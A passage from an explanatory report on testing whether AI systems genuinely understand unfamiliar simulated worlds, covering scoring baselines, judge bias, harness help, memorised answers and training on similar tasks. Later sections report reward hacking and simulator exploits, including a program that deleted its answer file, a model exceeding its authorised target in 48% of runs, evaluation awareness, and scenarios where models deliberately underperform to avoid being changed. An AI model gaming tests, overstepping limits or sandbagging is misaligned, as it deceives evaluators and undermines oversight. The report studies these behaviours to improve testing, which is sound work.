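The separate scores also need baselines. Opus 4.6 scored 44.2% on prediction, where guessing gives 16.7%, and 55.8% on planning. But a random player given 1,000 steps reached the planning goals 39.9% of the time, so some of the planning successes may be due more to easy goals than to knowledge of the rules.

A low score doesn't prove ignorance of the rules either, because the benchmark measures more than knowledge of the rules. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had the exact program behind every world, and it still scored below the human baseline on all three types of question. Its planner searched only ten steps ahead, and some worlds had random events it couldn't predict.

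While exploring, Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules in the worlds' programs at least once, compared with 92.5% for people, so it had seen most of the rules it later failed to apply. But it never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. People reset every world and often repeated similar actions afterwards, as an experimenter does to check a result.

### Separating understanding from cautious play

An AI can also succeed by avoiding anything it doesn't understand. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMem*, give the example of a robot that always pushes a ball slowly. Their system lets a robot learn principles from experience and measures how well those principles match what happens, using a score they call resonance:

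ρ = (active principles that agree with the outcome) / (all active principles)

If the robot used four principles to plan a push and the result agreed with three, ρ is 0.75. The researchers tested the system on packing irregular parts, pushing a ball around obstacles and stacking stones. In all three tasks, ρ rose from about 0.2 at the start to about 0.9 by the tenth episode. Episodes with ρ above 0.7 had task scores 2.3 times as high as those of the first three episodes.

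This measures prediction separately from success, but it only partly distinguishes understanding from caution. A robot that always pushes slowly can learn to predict slow pushes very well. Vague principles, such as "avoid hitting obstacles hard", also agree with most outcomes. Because the system discards hypotheses that keep failing, ρ can rise even if the remaining principles don't cover more of the world.

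These limits showed when the robot was given new types of ball. The principles it had learned with a soccer ball didn't improve its success rate, which stayed at one in ten. When it could also learn from the new balls, it succeeded four times in ten. The tester should therefore choose the events that the AI has to predict, include some that a cautious player would avoid, and record each prediction before showing the outcome. In the falling room, the tester could include drops of much heavier balls.

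### Can the judge be trusted?

Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single judge from the same model family as Opus 4.7. They find it reassuring that the judge scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher at three of the four round limits. But a judge slightly biased towards Claude could still score GPT-5.5 higher where its explanations were clearly better. At the 16-round limit, the two models' average scores were 0.61 and 0.59, so even a small bias could have reversed the order.

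One published verdict looks doubtful for a different reason. In a two-dimensional world with modified gravity, Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the new trajectories almost perfectly. The judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10, on the grounds that an inverse-square force matches the standard operator, the Laplacian, and not the world's "fractional" one. But in two dimensions the Laplacian gives a 1/r force, as the judge's comments on another world correctly state, and a fractional operator of order one half gives an inverse-square force. The model may therefore have found the right law and lost half its marks for not naming the mathematics behind it. If the hidden law was different, the prediction test was too narrow to reveal the difference.

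In another world, the judge gave Opus 4.7 full marks for describing an outward push that grows with distance, although the model never used the expected name, "Hubble flow". The rubrics differ between worlds, so this doesn't prove the judge was inconsistent, but testers should decide in advance whether naming a concept matters.

NewtonBench's judge nearly always agreed with human experts, but it only had to decide whether two equations were equivalent. Judging an explanation leaves more room for disagreement. Like LongChang, DiscoverPhysics needs outside judges and human graders, especially for explanations close to the pass mark. Short yes-or-no questions would also help, because it is easier to check whether an explanation says that the force reverses with time than to decide whether it deserves an 8 or a 9.

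### Pass marks and repeated attempts

An explanation passes with a score of 9 and fails with an 8, but the published rubric for the exponentially fading force gives the judge no basis for separating the two. All scores from 7 to 9 share one description, an answer that has the right idea but misses a quantitative detail. Wiemann and colleagues concede that both pass marks are somewhat arbitrary and publish the average scores as well. Testers could also report how the ranking changes when the pass mark moves to 0.8 or 1.0 for explanations and to 0.05 or 0.2 for errors.

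Refitting constants can distort the prediction score. In one run, Opus 4.7 submitted the correct law of gravity for its world with the correct constant, 0.159. The scoring program refitted the constant to four noisy trajectories, which changed it to 0.191 and made the force 20% too strong. The law still passed, but part of its error came from the refit. A tester could avoid this by also scoring the law with the AI's own constants.

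Best-of-five scores reward repeated tries. A model with a 20% chance of passing a world on each attempt has a 67% chance of passing it at least once in five. The score also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, but a scientist in a new world would have five conflicting reports and no answer key to check them against.

If Opus 4.7 had the same 26.4% chance of passing on each attempt in every world, it would have passed about 78% of worlds within five attempts. It passed 50%, so its successes were concentrated in certain worlds. Even in the 11 worlds it passed at least once, it was far from reliable, succeeding in an average of about 2.6 of its five attempts. The share of worlds that a model passes in all five attempts would be a better measure of reliability.

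### A recommended set of scores

A tester who wants to know whether an AI understood an unfamiliar world should report at least these scores:

- **Goal:** success on a new case at the first attempt, with the number of actions used while learning.
- **Prediction:** the error on events the tester chooses, with separate figures for cases inside and outside the range the AI explored.
- **Explanation:** the share of yes-or-no questions about the law that the AI's statement answers correctly, with human checks on the judge.

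Ying and colleagues suggest questioning an AI at different levels of abstraction, from general principles to the mass of a particular object. This would help show whether a vague explanation reflects poor understanding or only poor wording. Testers should base all scores on single attempts and also report the share of worlds the AI passes every time.

In the table below, high prediction means accurate predictions outside the explored range as well as inside it.

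| Goal | Prediction | Explanation | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The AI understood the world, unless it had help or found a shortcut. |
| High | High | Low | It has a working formula but can't say what it means, or the judge made a mistake. |
| High | Low | High | It has the right idea but calculates badly, and reached the goal by adjusting as it went. |
| High | Low | Low | It succeeded through trial and error, caution, luck or a shortcut. |
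| Low | High | High | It understood the world but planned or acted badly. |
| Low | High | Low | It fitted the data well but could neither explain the result nor use it. |
| Low | Low | High | It wrote faulty code, guessed the law without being able to use it, or met a lenient judge. |
| Low | Low | Low | The trial found no sign of understanding. |

The tester has to classify each run separately, because averages can hide which results occurred together. A model that predicts well in half its runs and explains well in the other half would have the same averages as one that does both well in half its runs and neither well in the rest, but only the second would have shown that it can do both in the same run.

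## Checking a success for shortcuts

An AI can score high for goal, prediction and explanation through recall, preparation, help from the harness or a simulator exploit. These shortcuts leave different traces, so the tester has to check for each one separately.

### Recall

A tester can check for recall by setting the same task in worlds that differ only in their physical law. Suppose the light ball in the falling room hangs at 10 bricks and the heavy ball has 16 times the mass of the light one. The right height for the heavy ball is 10 bricks under ordinary gravity and 2.5 under the law that Yang and colleagues published. The tester adds a third room with an unpublished law, in which acceleration is inversely proportional to the fourth root of mass, and the right height there is 5. An AI that uses its own measurements can get all three right. One that relies on school physics will choose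 10 in every room, and one that remembers the published law may choose 2.5 in every room, so wrong answers can show what the AI remembered.

The tester should also look at when the AI gives the right answer. If it repeatedly picks the right height out of 100 before it has dropped anything, luck is a poor explanation, and it probably knew the answer already.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did something similar on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model stated the hidden rules of one game, which used common mechanics, before making its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The model probably knew games like the first one, but this isn't proof of recall, because the opening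 picture may have contained clues.

A model's written reasoning can also contain knowledge that wasn't in the task. The best-known example is from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. People see the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as coloured grids, but ARC Prize gave the model only arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in ARC's colour code. A model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right one time in 90.

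Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, take this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC material. They can't tell whether that was deliberate, and they concede that they can't measure how much it helped. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle, so the example shows that the model knew the format but doesn't show that it had memorised answers. Recall is still possible when the reasoning contains no such slips, because a model can use what it remembers without writing it down.

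### Preparation on lookalike tasks

Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can train it on so many similar tasks that the secret ones are no longer unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. The developer has a model invent tasks like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats the process, which can produce millions of tasks.

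Keeping the test rooms secret is a weak defence against this method. Suppose a tester builds rooms from 20 properties that could affect falling, 50 exponents and 100 ways of combining the two with a second force. That gives 100,000 kinds of room. A developer who knows the recipe trains an AI on a million rooms chosen at random, so the AI sees each kind about ten times on average. The chance that it never sees a particular kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Even if the tester keeps all 55 test rooms secret, the AI will almost certainly have practised on every kind among them. But the million practice rooms won't include a kind that the recipe can't produce, such as one in which falling depends on how long someone held the ball.

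Private worlds should therefore differ in kind from public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, and the two sets were much alike. ARC-AGI-3 reverses that balance, and its private games have a broader range of mechanics that overlap little with the public ones. Scores on the public games already seem to be a poor guide to performance on the private ones. ARC Prize reports that a prize-winning entrant in its 2026 competition found public scores unreliable for predicting leaderboard position.

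A higher score on public games than on private ones doesn't prove that a model was prepared for the public ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on its semi-private ones, but the semi-private games are also harder for people. ARC-AGI-3's human baseline corrects for only part of this difference in difficulty, because it leaves out people who failed to finish. To detect preparation, a tester can have people play both sets and check whether the AI's score falls further than theirs.

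Another way to check is to compare a model's progress on two tests, only one of which its developer could have prepared for. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, where it was statistically tied with two other models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 5 is also the first Opus model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on genre-specific data, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits the gain to better reasoning, and Anthropic hasn't explained it. Both explanations could be true, because training on exploration games may teach a model to explore.

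### Help from the harness

The people who build a harness can put their own insight into it. As an extreme demonstration, ARC-AGI-3's developers released a harness that needs no intelligence and scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

Most harnesses are less blatant, and their contribution is harder to judge. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its developers hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let the model run code to search its own history. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the Duke harness.

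*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grids and send commands, since it could win with the right strategy. The second is that performance with a specially built harness is a poor measure of general intelligence, because success on games the harness's builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The evidence for the second conclusion is mixed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as a result on a known environment, but TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked from. So the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which suggests it supplied a useful ability that only some games require.

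A harness can also supply a method of investigation. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They report 98.98% on the public set with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though ARC Prize hasn't verified that figure. They ran Opus 4.8 first, then used Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which raised the figure. Even if the figure is right, some of the credit belongs to the people who told the models to use this method, because the result shows that the models could carry it out, not that they would have chosen it.

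A tester can separate the AI's contribution from the harness's by varying each one. In the falling room, that means running the AI with the full harness and with a minimal one, then running a much weaker model with the full harness. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the harness accounts for most of the success. The tester should repeat the comparison in a world that the harness's builders haven't seen. Making its own tools during the test, however, is part of the AI's performance. In one setup that allowed it to run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver for an ARC-AGI-3 game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

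### ARC-AGI-3 scores and the dispute over memory

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The Decoder first reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. The paper's April version put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini at 0.40%, but the order means little when scores are this low. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released about three months later. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

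GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness that uses memory features designed by OpenAI.

The dispute about which score to believe had begun in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it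 produced a sixth as much text.

| Model and games | Official harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning, public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning, semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning, semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning, semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI thinks a test should use the settings people use in practice, because every score measures a model together with its setup. ARC Prize wants one simple interface for all providers, so that differences between scores reflect differences between models. ARC Prize points out that its harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that the model can choose what to write down. It thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

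The two sides have since moved closer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

For a tester who wants to know whether an AI can work out a rule, OpenAI has the better argument about memory. The people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Keeping an AI's reasoning also adds no information about the game, unlike a harness that contains a strategy. But the provider's harness makes it harder to check for recall, because the tester can't see the reasoning it preserves but can read the notes in the Standard harness.

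TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The memory features clearly matter a great deal, but the title goes too far. The same two features took GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model. TNW is right that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes two harnesses. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

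OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees that the model passed, and found that Astra, when run with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and goals and always respond in the same way. Neither account shows how much training on similar games contributed to the result. Astra, like Opus 5, could have had such training because it came out after the format was public.

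### Simulator exploits

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures by repeatedly copying the best performers with random changes. Several of the winners had exploited a flaw:

- Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures that moved fast. Some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that simply fell over, because falling gave them a high speed. He had to let the creatures settle before he measured them.
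- Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, which counted as a gentle landing.
- A program for repairing software had to make another program's output match a file of correct answers. It deleted the file, and the scoring code then accepted an empty output.

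No evolved program intended to cheat. Selection kept whatever scored well, and the same can happen when developers train an AI on rewards.

The carrier case is hard to judge in an unfamiliar-physics trial because the tester has asked the AI to find strange laws. To an AI inside the simulation, a force that drops to zero when it becomes enormous is just another one. Discovering the overflow and using it could take real investigative skill. The tester should fix the bug and run the trial again, but shouldn't call the AI dishonest. Deleting the answer file is different because it interferes with the scoring from outside the world and requires no knowledge of the world's laws.

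Many exploits show up when the tester replays a solution under slightly different conditions. Suppose the falling room's simulator moves the balls in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the scoring code counts a success if both balls touch the floor during the same step. The light ball takes 1.43 seconds to fall ten bricks. A ball of mass 16 passes the test when dropped from 2.5 bricks, the correct height, but also from 2.6 or 2.7. With steps of 0.01 seconds, only 2.5 passes. A solution that works only with the coarse step depends on the simulator. The tester can also replay solutions in a second simulator written by someone else, which is unlikely to share the first one's bugs. Another check is to watch the runs for impossible energies or speeds.

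ARC-AGI-3's cap on level scores stops an exploit from distorting the average. But an AI that wins through a flaw still gets full marks for the level, so the cap does not help identify exploits.

Testers also have to decide how to count the exploits they find. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it counted cheating. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR didn't regard the figures as robust. Suppose an AI succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves out the cheating runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. For a test of understanding, the 40% figure is the safest, but the tester should also publish the number of cheating runs, since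 an AI that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

An AI may be more likely to go beyond a task's limits when it can't find an honest solution. OpenAI tested this with difficult or impossible tasks and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures are the company's own and come from one test.

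### The right answer from the wrong model

An AI can succeed without shortcuts and still have a false picture of the world. Wiemann and colleagues give a historical example. Physicists derived the Lorentz transformations, which relate measurements by observers in relative motion, to explain electromagnetic phenomena. The equations were right, but no one understood why until Einstein saw that they follow from the constant speed of light.

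*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious mismatch. The researchers trained a model of the same general type as a language model on the orbits of simulated planets, and it learned to predict future positions very accurately. Newton predicted orbits using a force law, so they tested whether the model had learned something equivalent. They trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet, then used an equation-fitting program to find a formula that matched its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which solar systems they sampled.

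The model seems to have learned shortcuts that work for orbits but don't form a single law. The study doesn't show that large language models do the same, since this was a specialised model trained only on orbits. The extra training could also have failed to reveal something the model had learned. Still, anyone who had looked only at its predictions would have concluded that it had learned Newton's mechanics.

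The changing formula suggests a check for the falling room. The tester gives fresh copies of the AI different sets of practice balls and compares the laws they reach. An AI that has found the square-root law will reach it from any reasonable set, but one that fits a quadratic will get a different formula from each. For a ball of mass 36, whose correct height is 1.7 bricks, the quadratic gives 9.8 bricks when fitted to practice masses of 4, 9 and 16, and 4.6 when fitted to masses of 4, 9 and 25.

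Another check is to read the reasoning behind the AI's answer, as Ríos-García and colleagues did for agents in eight scientific fields. According to Wiemann and colleagues' summary of the results, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning traces and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26%. They reasoned this way even when their final answer was correct, so a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning in such systems.

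The 68% doesn't mean that 68% of the successes were undeserved, because an agent may rightly ignore a reading that is only noise, and the written trace may leave out some of what influenced the answer. The tester can get a clearer result by planting one reading that contradicts the AI's current hypothesis and checking whether the AI takes it into account in its next experiment.

### Changing one feature after a success

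In a transfer test, evaluators change one feature of a world after the AI has succeeded there, then check whether the AI revises its solution. The test doesn't require anyone to interpret a trace, and it works for solvers that can't explain themselves.

Researchers have checked for shortcuts in birds using the Aesop's fable task, in which food floats out of reach in a tube of water and the bird can raise it by dropping in stones. A bird that does so may understand that stones displace water, or it may have learned only that dropping stones brings food. To find out, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues varied the task in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement by New Caledonian Crows* (2014). The crows preferred a tube of water to a tube of sand, objects that sink to objects that float, solid objects to hollow ones, and a high water level to a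 low one. All of these choices make sense if the crows understood something about displacement.

The crows failed two other versions. In one, they didn't take the width of the tube into account, although a stone raises the water further in a narrow tube. In the other, the food floated in a tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes. A hidden pipe connected one of the wide tubes to the food's tube, so only stones dropped into that one raised the food. The crows never came to prefer the connected tube.

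The crows' failure in the hidden-pipe version helps to interpret their successes. The food still rose whenever a crow chose correctly, so if the crows had merely been repeating whatever moved the food closer, they should have learned this version too, given enough practice. They probably relied on seeing the stone and the food in the same water. Jelbert and colleagues describe the birds' understanding as sophisticated but incomplete, and comparable to that of children aged five to seven. A single success in the basic task couldn't have shown that their understanding was sophisticated or that it was incomplete.

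In the falling room, suppose an AI has made balls of mass 1 and 4 land together from 10 and 5 bricks. The tester could then make any of these changes:

| Change | What an AI that understands should do |
|---|---|
| Paint the heavy ball another colour. | Keep it at 5 bricks, perhaps after a quick check. |
| Halve gravity for both balls and say so. | Keep both heights, because both falls slow down equally. |
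| Replace the heavy ball with one of mass 16. | Move it to 2.5 bricks at the first attempt. |
| Restore ordinary gravity without saying so. | Miss once, test again, and move the ball to 10 bricks. |

Two of the changes should not affect the solution, which catches an AI that adjusts its answer whenever the tester changes something. The secret return to ordinary gravity most resembles the hidden pipe. The AI can't know about it in advance, so the first miss shouldn't count against it, but its response to the miss matters. Raising the ball a little at a time until the landings match is only trial and error, whereas dropping balls of several masses shows that the AI suspects the law itself has changed.

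The tester should make one change at a time, each in a separate copy of the successful run. If several features change at once and the AI fails, the tester can't tell which change it missed.

### An audit of one success

Suppose an AI of unknown design enters the strict version of the falling room. It practises with masses of 4 and 9, then gets one attempt to place a ball of mass 16 at one of 100 heights. It succeeds in 18 of 20 fresh copies of the room, and it states the square-root law in its reports. Random guessing would almost never do so well. The numbers here are invented.

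The tester first replays the recordings, because this needs no new runs. The simulator originally used steps of 0.1 seconds. When the tester replays the recordings with steps of 0.01 seconds, the successes drop from 18 to 15, because in three of them the AI had placed the ball at 2.6 or 2.7 bricks, which works only with the longer steps.

In the matched room with ordinary gravity, the AI succeeds in all 20 trials. This shows that it can work the controls, though it needed only school physics to find the answer. In the matched room with the unpublished law, where acceleration falls with the fourth root of mass, it succeeds in only seven of 20. In nine of the 13 failures, it puts the ball at exactly 2.5 bricks, the answer under the published law. Random errors would hardly ever land on the same wrong height nine times, so the AI evidently remembered the published law and often relied on it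 instead of its own measurements. Most of the original 15 successes may therefore have been recall.

The tester then checks whether the harness explains the seven successes in the unpublished room. The harness includes a routine for fitting powers of the mass, so the tester removes that routine. The AI still succeeds six times in 20, which is no real change, and a much weaker model with the full harness succeeds once, so the harness doesn't explain the result.

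To see whether the AI found the law in the seven runs or just a curve that fits the practice range, the tester asks in each run for the drop height of a ball of mass 81, far outside that range. In five runs, the AI gives the right answer, 3.3 bricks. The tester then secretly restores ordinary gravity in those five, and the AI misses on the first drop in all of them. In four, it goes back to testing different masses and ends at 10 bricks, and in the other it raises the ball a tenth of a brick at a time.

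The remaining possible shortcut is that the AI trained on similar rooms. Its makers won't say what they trained it on, so the tester builds a different kind of room, where a ball falls more slowly the longer someone has held it. Twelve of 20 people find the rule, but the AI finds it in only one of 20 runs. The AI may have trained on many rooms where mass matters and none where time does, or it may be bad at noticing when time matters.

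The tester can report that when falling depends on mass in an unfamiliar way, the AI finds the right height in about a third of its attempts (7 of 20, consistent with a true rate of 15 to 59%), and that in most of those successes it has a law it can extend and revise. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that the AI discovers physical laws 90% of the time.

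## Testing an AI that may know it is being tested

The audit of the falling room took every run as the AI's best attempt. But an AI that recognises the room as a test might try harder than usual, look for the scoring rule or fail on purpose. Studies of the problem measure four different things:

- The AI tells a test from real use. This is test awareness.
- It says so, in its answer or in its written reasoning.
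- It behaves differently because it thinks it is in a test.
- It scores below its ability on purpose. This is deliberate underperformance, which researchers often call sandbagging.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. An AI might say that the falling room looks like a test, then put the heavy ball at the wrong height only because it hasn't found the law. Another might recognise the test and deliberately underperform without mentioning it.

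### Telling a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 language models and asked questions whose answers would suggest a test or real use, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. For each model, they selected up to five of 20 questions, the ones that worked best for that model on a fifth of the records. A record's score was the share of these questions on which the model's answer suggested a test.

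The researchers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families, so newer systems may do better still.

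Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Writing style also affected the models' scores. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have accounted for none.

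Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a stronger effect of this kind in 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models beat chance at telling tests from real requests. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then varied the prompts' format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, apparently because it had relied more on the format of benchmark questions than on their purpose.

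### Knowing without saying so

A model may register that it is in a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a signal inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described real use or a test. They averaged the difference in activations within each pair:

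v = (1/16) · Σ (a(real use) − a(test))

This average is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a new prompt's internal score is its position along that direction. In every model, the score at the best layer separated benchmark prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Picking the best layer makes the result look somewhat better, since some other layers did no better than chance.

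Heidari and colleagues also had the models answer 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each, and a model judge rated how clearly each output showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3. Depending on the model, 93.9 to 99.8% of outputs scored 0. Prompts with a more test-like internal score were hardly more likely to produce such statements (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). But when the researchers pushed the activations towards the "test" end during generation, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models that clearly responded to the push. The internal signal can therefore influence a model's output, though it normally predicts little about it.

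The finding that models rarely mention being tested is less secure. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge found signs of awareness in 57 to 67% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo 3 models, compared with about 3 to 6% on the coarser scale. Most of the positive ratings on the 0 to 100 scale were near the top. The researchers say the choice of scale makes little difference to their findings, but a tester would need people to read a sample of the outputs before relying on either rate. The weak link between the internal score and the models' statements appeared on both scales.

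Rates of stated awareness also differ between models and tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw the rate in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20% to 80% during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested, but says they were probably sometimes aware without showing it. A tester therefore can't conclude that an AI hasn't recognised a test just because it never mentions one.

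### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026) found that open reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. According to Heidari and colleagues, the researchers compared responses the models had produced themselves, and also started the models' reasoning with prepared text. A prompt that makes a model mention testing may also make it cautious for other reasons, so adding the mention themselves let the researchers separate its effect from the prompt's.

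Heidari and colleagues also describe contrary results. Aranguri and Bloom found that saying it was being tested made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how tests are designed, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Knecht and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence that the remark itself often has little effect in the models they studied, but it is weaker evidence about awareness that a model doesn't state.

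Nayan and colleagues changed the framing of harmful requests and measured how 35 models responded. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. The models may have been more careful whenever a prompt suggested that the answer mattered, rather than only when they were told they were being observed.

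The same researchers compared six measures of awareness across their models, including recognition of tests, the internal signal and sensitivity to framing. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures correlated significantly, with models that recognised tests better being less swayed by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79). They conclude that test awareness is not a single capability. Noise may explain part of this, because many of the small models scored near chance on some measures, and noisy measures correlate weakly even when they reflect the same ability. Still, a tester can't use a model's score on one measure to infer its scores on the others.

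### Scoring low on purpose

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that frontier models can do badly on selected tests when told to, and that some have underperformed strategically without being told to. The second finding comes from scenarios that researchers built to see whether this could happen, so it doesn't show how often it happens elsewhere.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes one such scenario. The model is told that its goal is to help as many users as possible. It is also told that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead to changes that stop it from pursuing this goal, so it should underperform. The model then learns that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer would put it over the limit. A model judge reads the whole transcript, and a wrong answer counts as deliberate only if the judge finds that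 the model chose it on purpose. The judge is necessary because a low score alone could just as well mean that the model didn't know the answers.

None of these experiments involved unfamiliar physics. A model has no obvious reason to hide that it can work out how balls fall, but it might have one if it believed that showing scientific ability would lead its developer to restrict it.

### A world that gives the test away

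An AI can recognize most tests by their wording or layout. It can also recognize an unfamiliar-physics trial by its subject, because no AI in ordinary use should find that heavy balls fall more slowly than light ones. In DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues open every session by telling the agent that its task is to discover scientific laws "in a simulated universe". LongChang's opening request contains no such statement, but even the normal control, which Yang and colleagues describe as a room with three movable balls and a decorative tile, looks more like a test than a real problem.

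Strange physics is stronger evidence that an AI is in a simulation than that it is being tested. Game designers invent their own laws of gravity, and one of them might want an AI to document how objects fall. But such jobs are rare, so an AI that suspects a test will usually be right. This rarity also makes EvalDetectBench's method hard to apply here, since there are few real uses of altered worlds to compare with the tests.

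Another complication is that the same observation gives the AI evidence about both the altered physics and the test. An AI that sees the heavy ball land late learns something about the altered law and also learns that the room isn't real, while an AI that overlooks the late landing misses both. Runs in which the AI mentions a test would therefore succeed more often than other runs even if awareness of the test had no effect on performance.

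To measure the effect, the tester could tell half of the fresh copies at the start that they are being tested and say nothing about testing to the others. Everything else has to be the same for both groups, including any warning that the physics may be unusual, because instructions alone can change how an AI explores. Some of the uninformed copies will guess that they are being tested, so the difference between the groups will probably understate the effect.

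### Could an AI see through the simulation?

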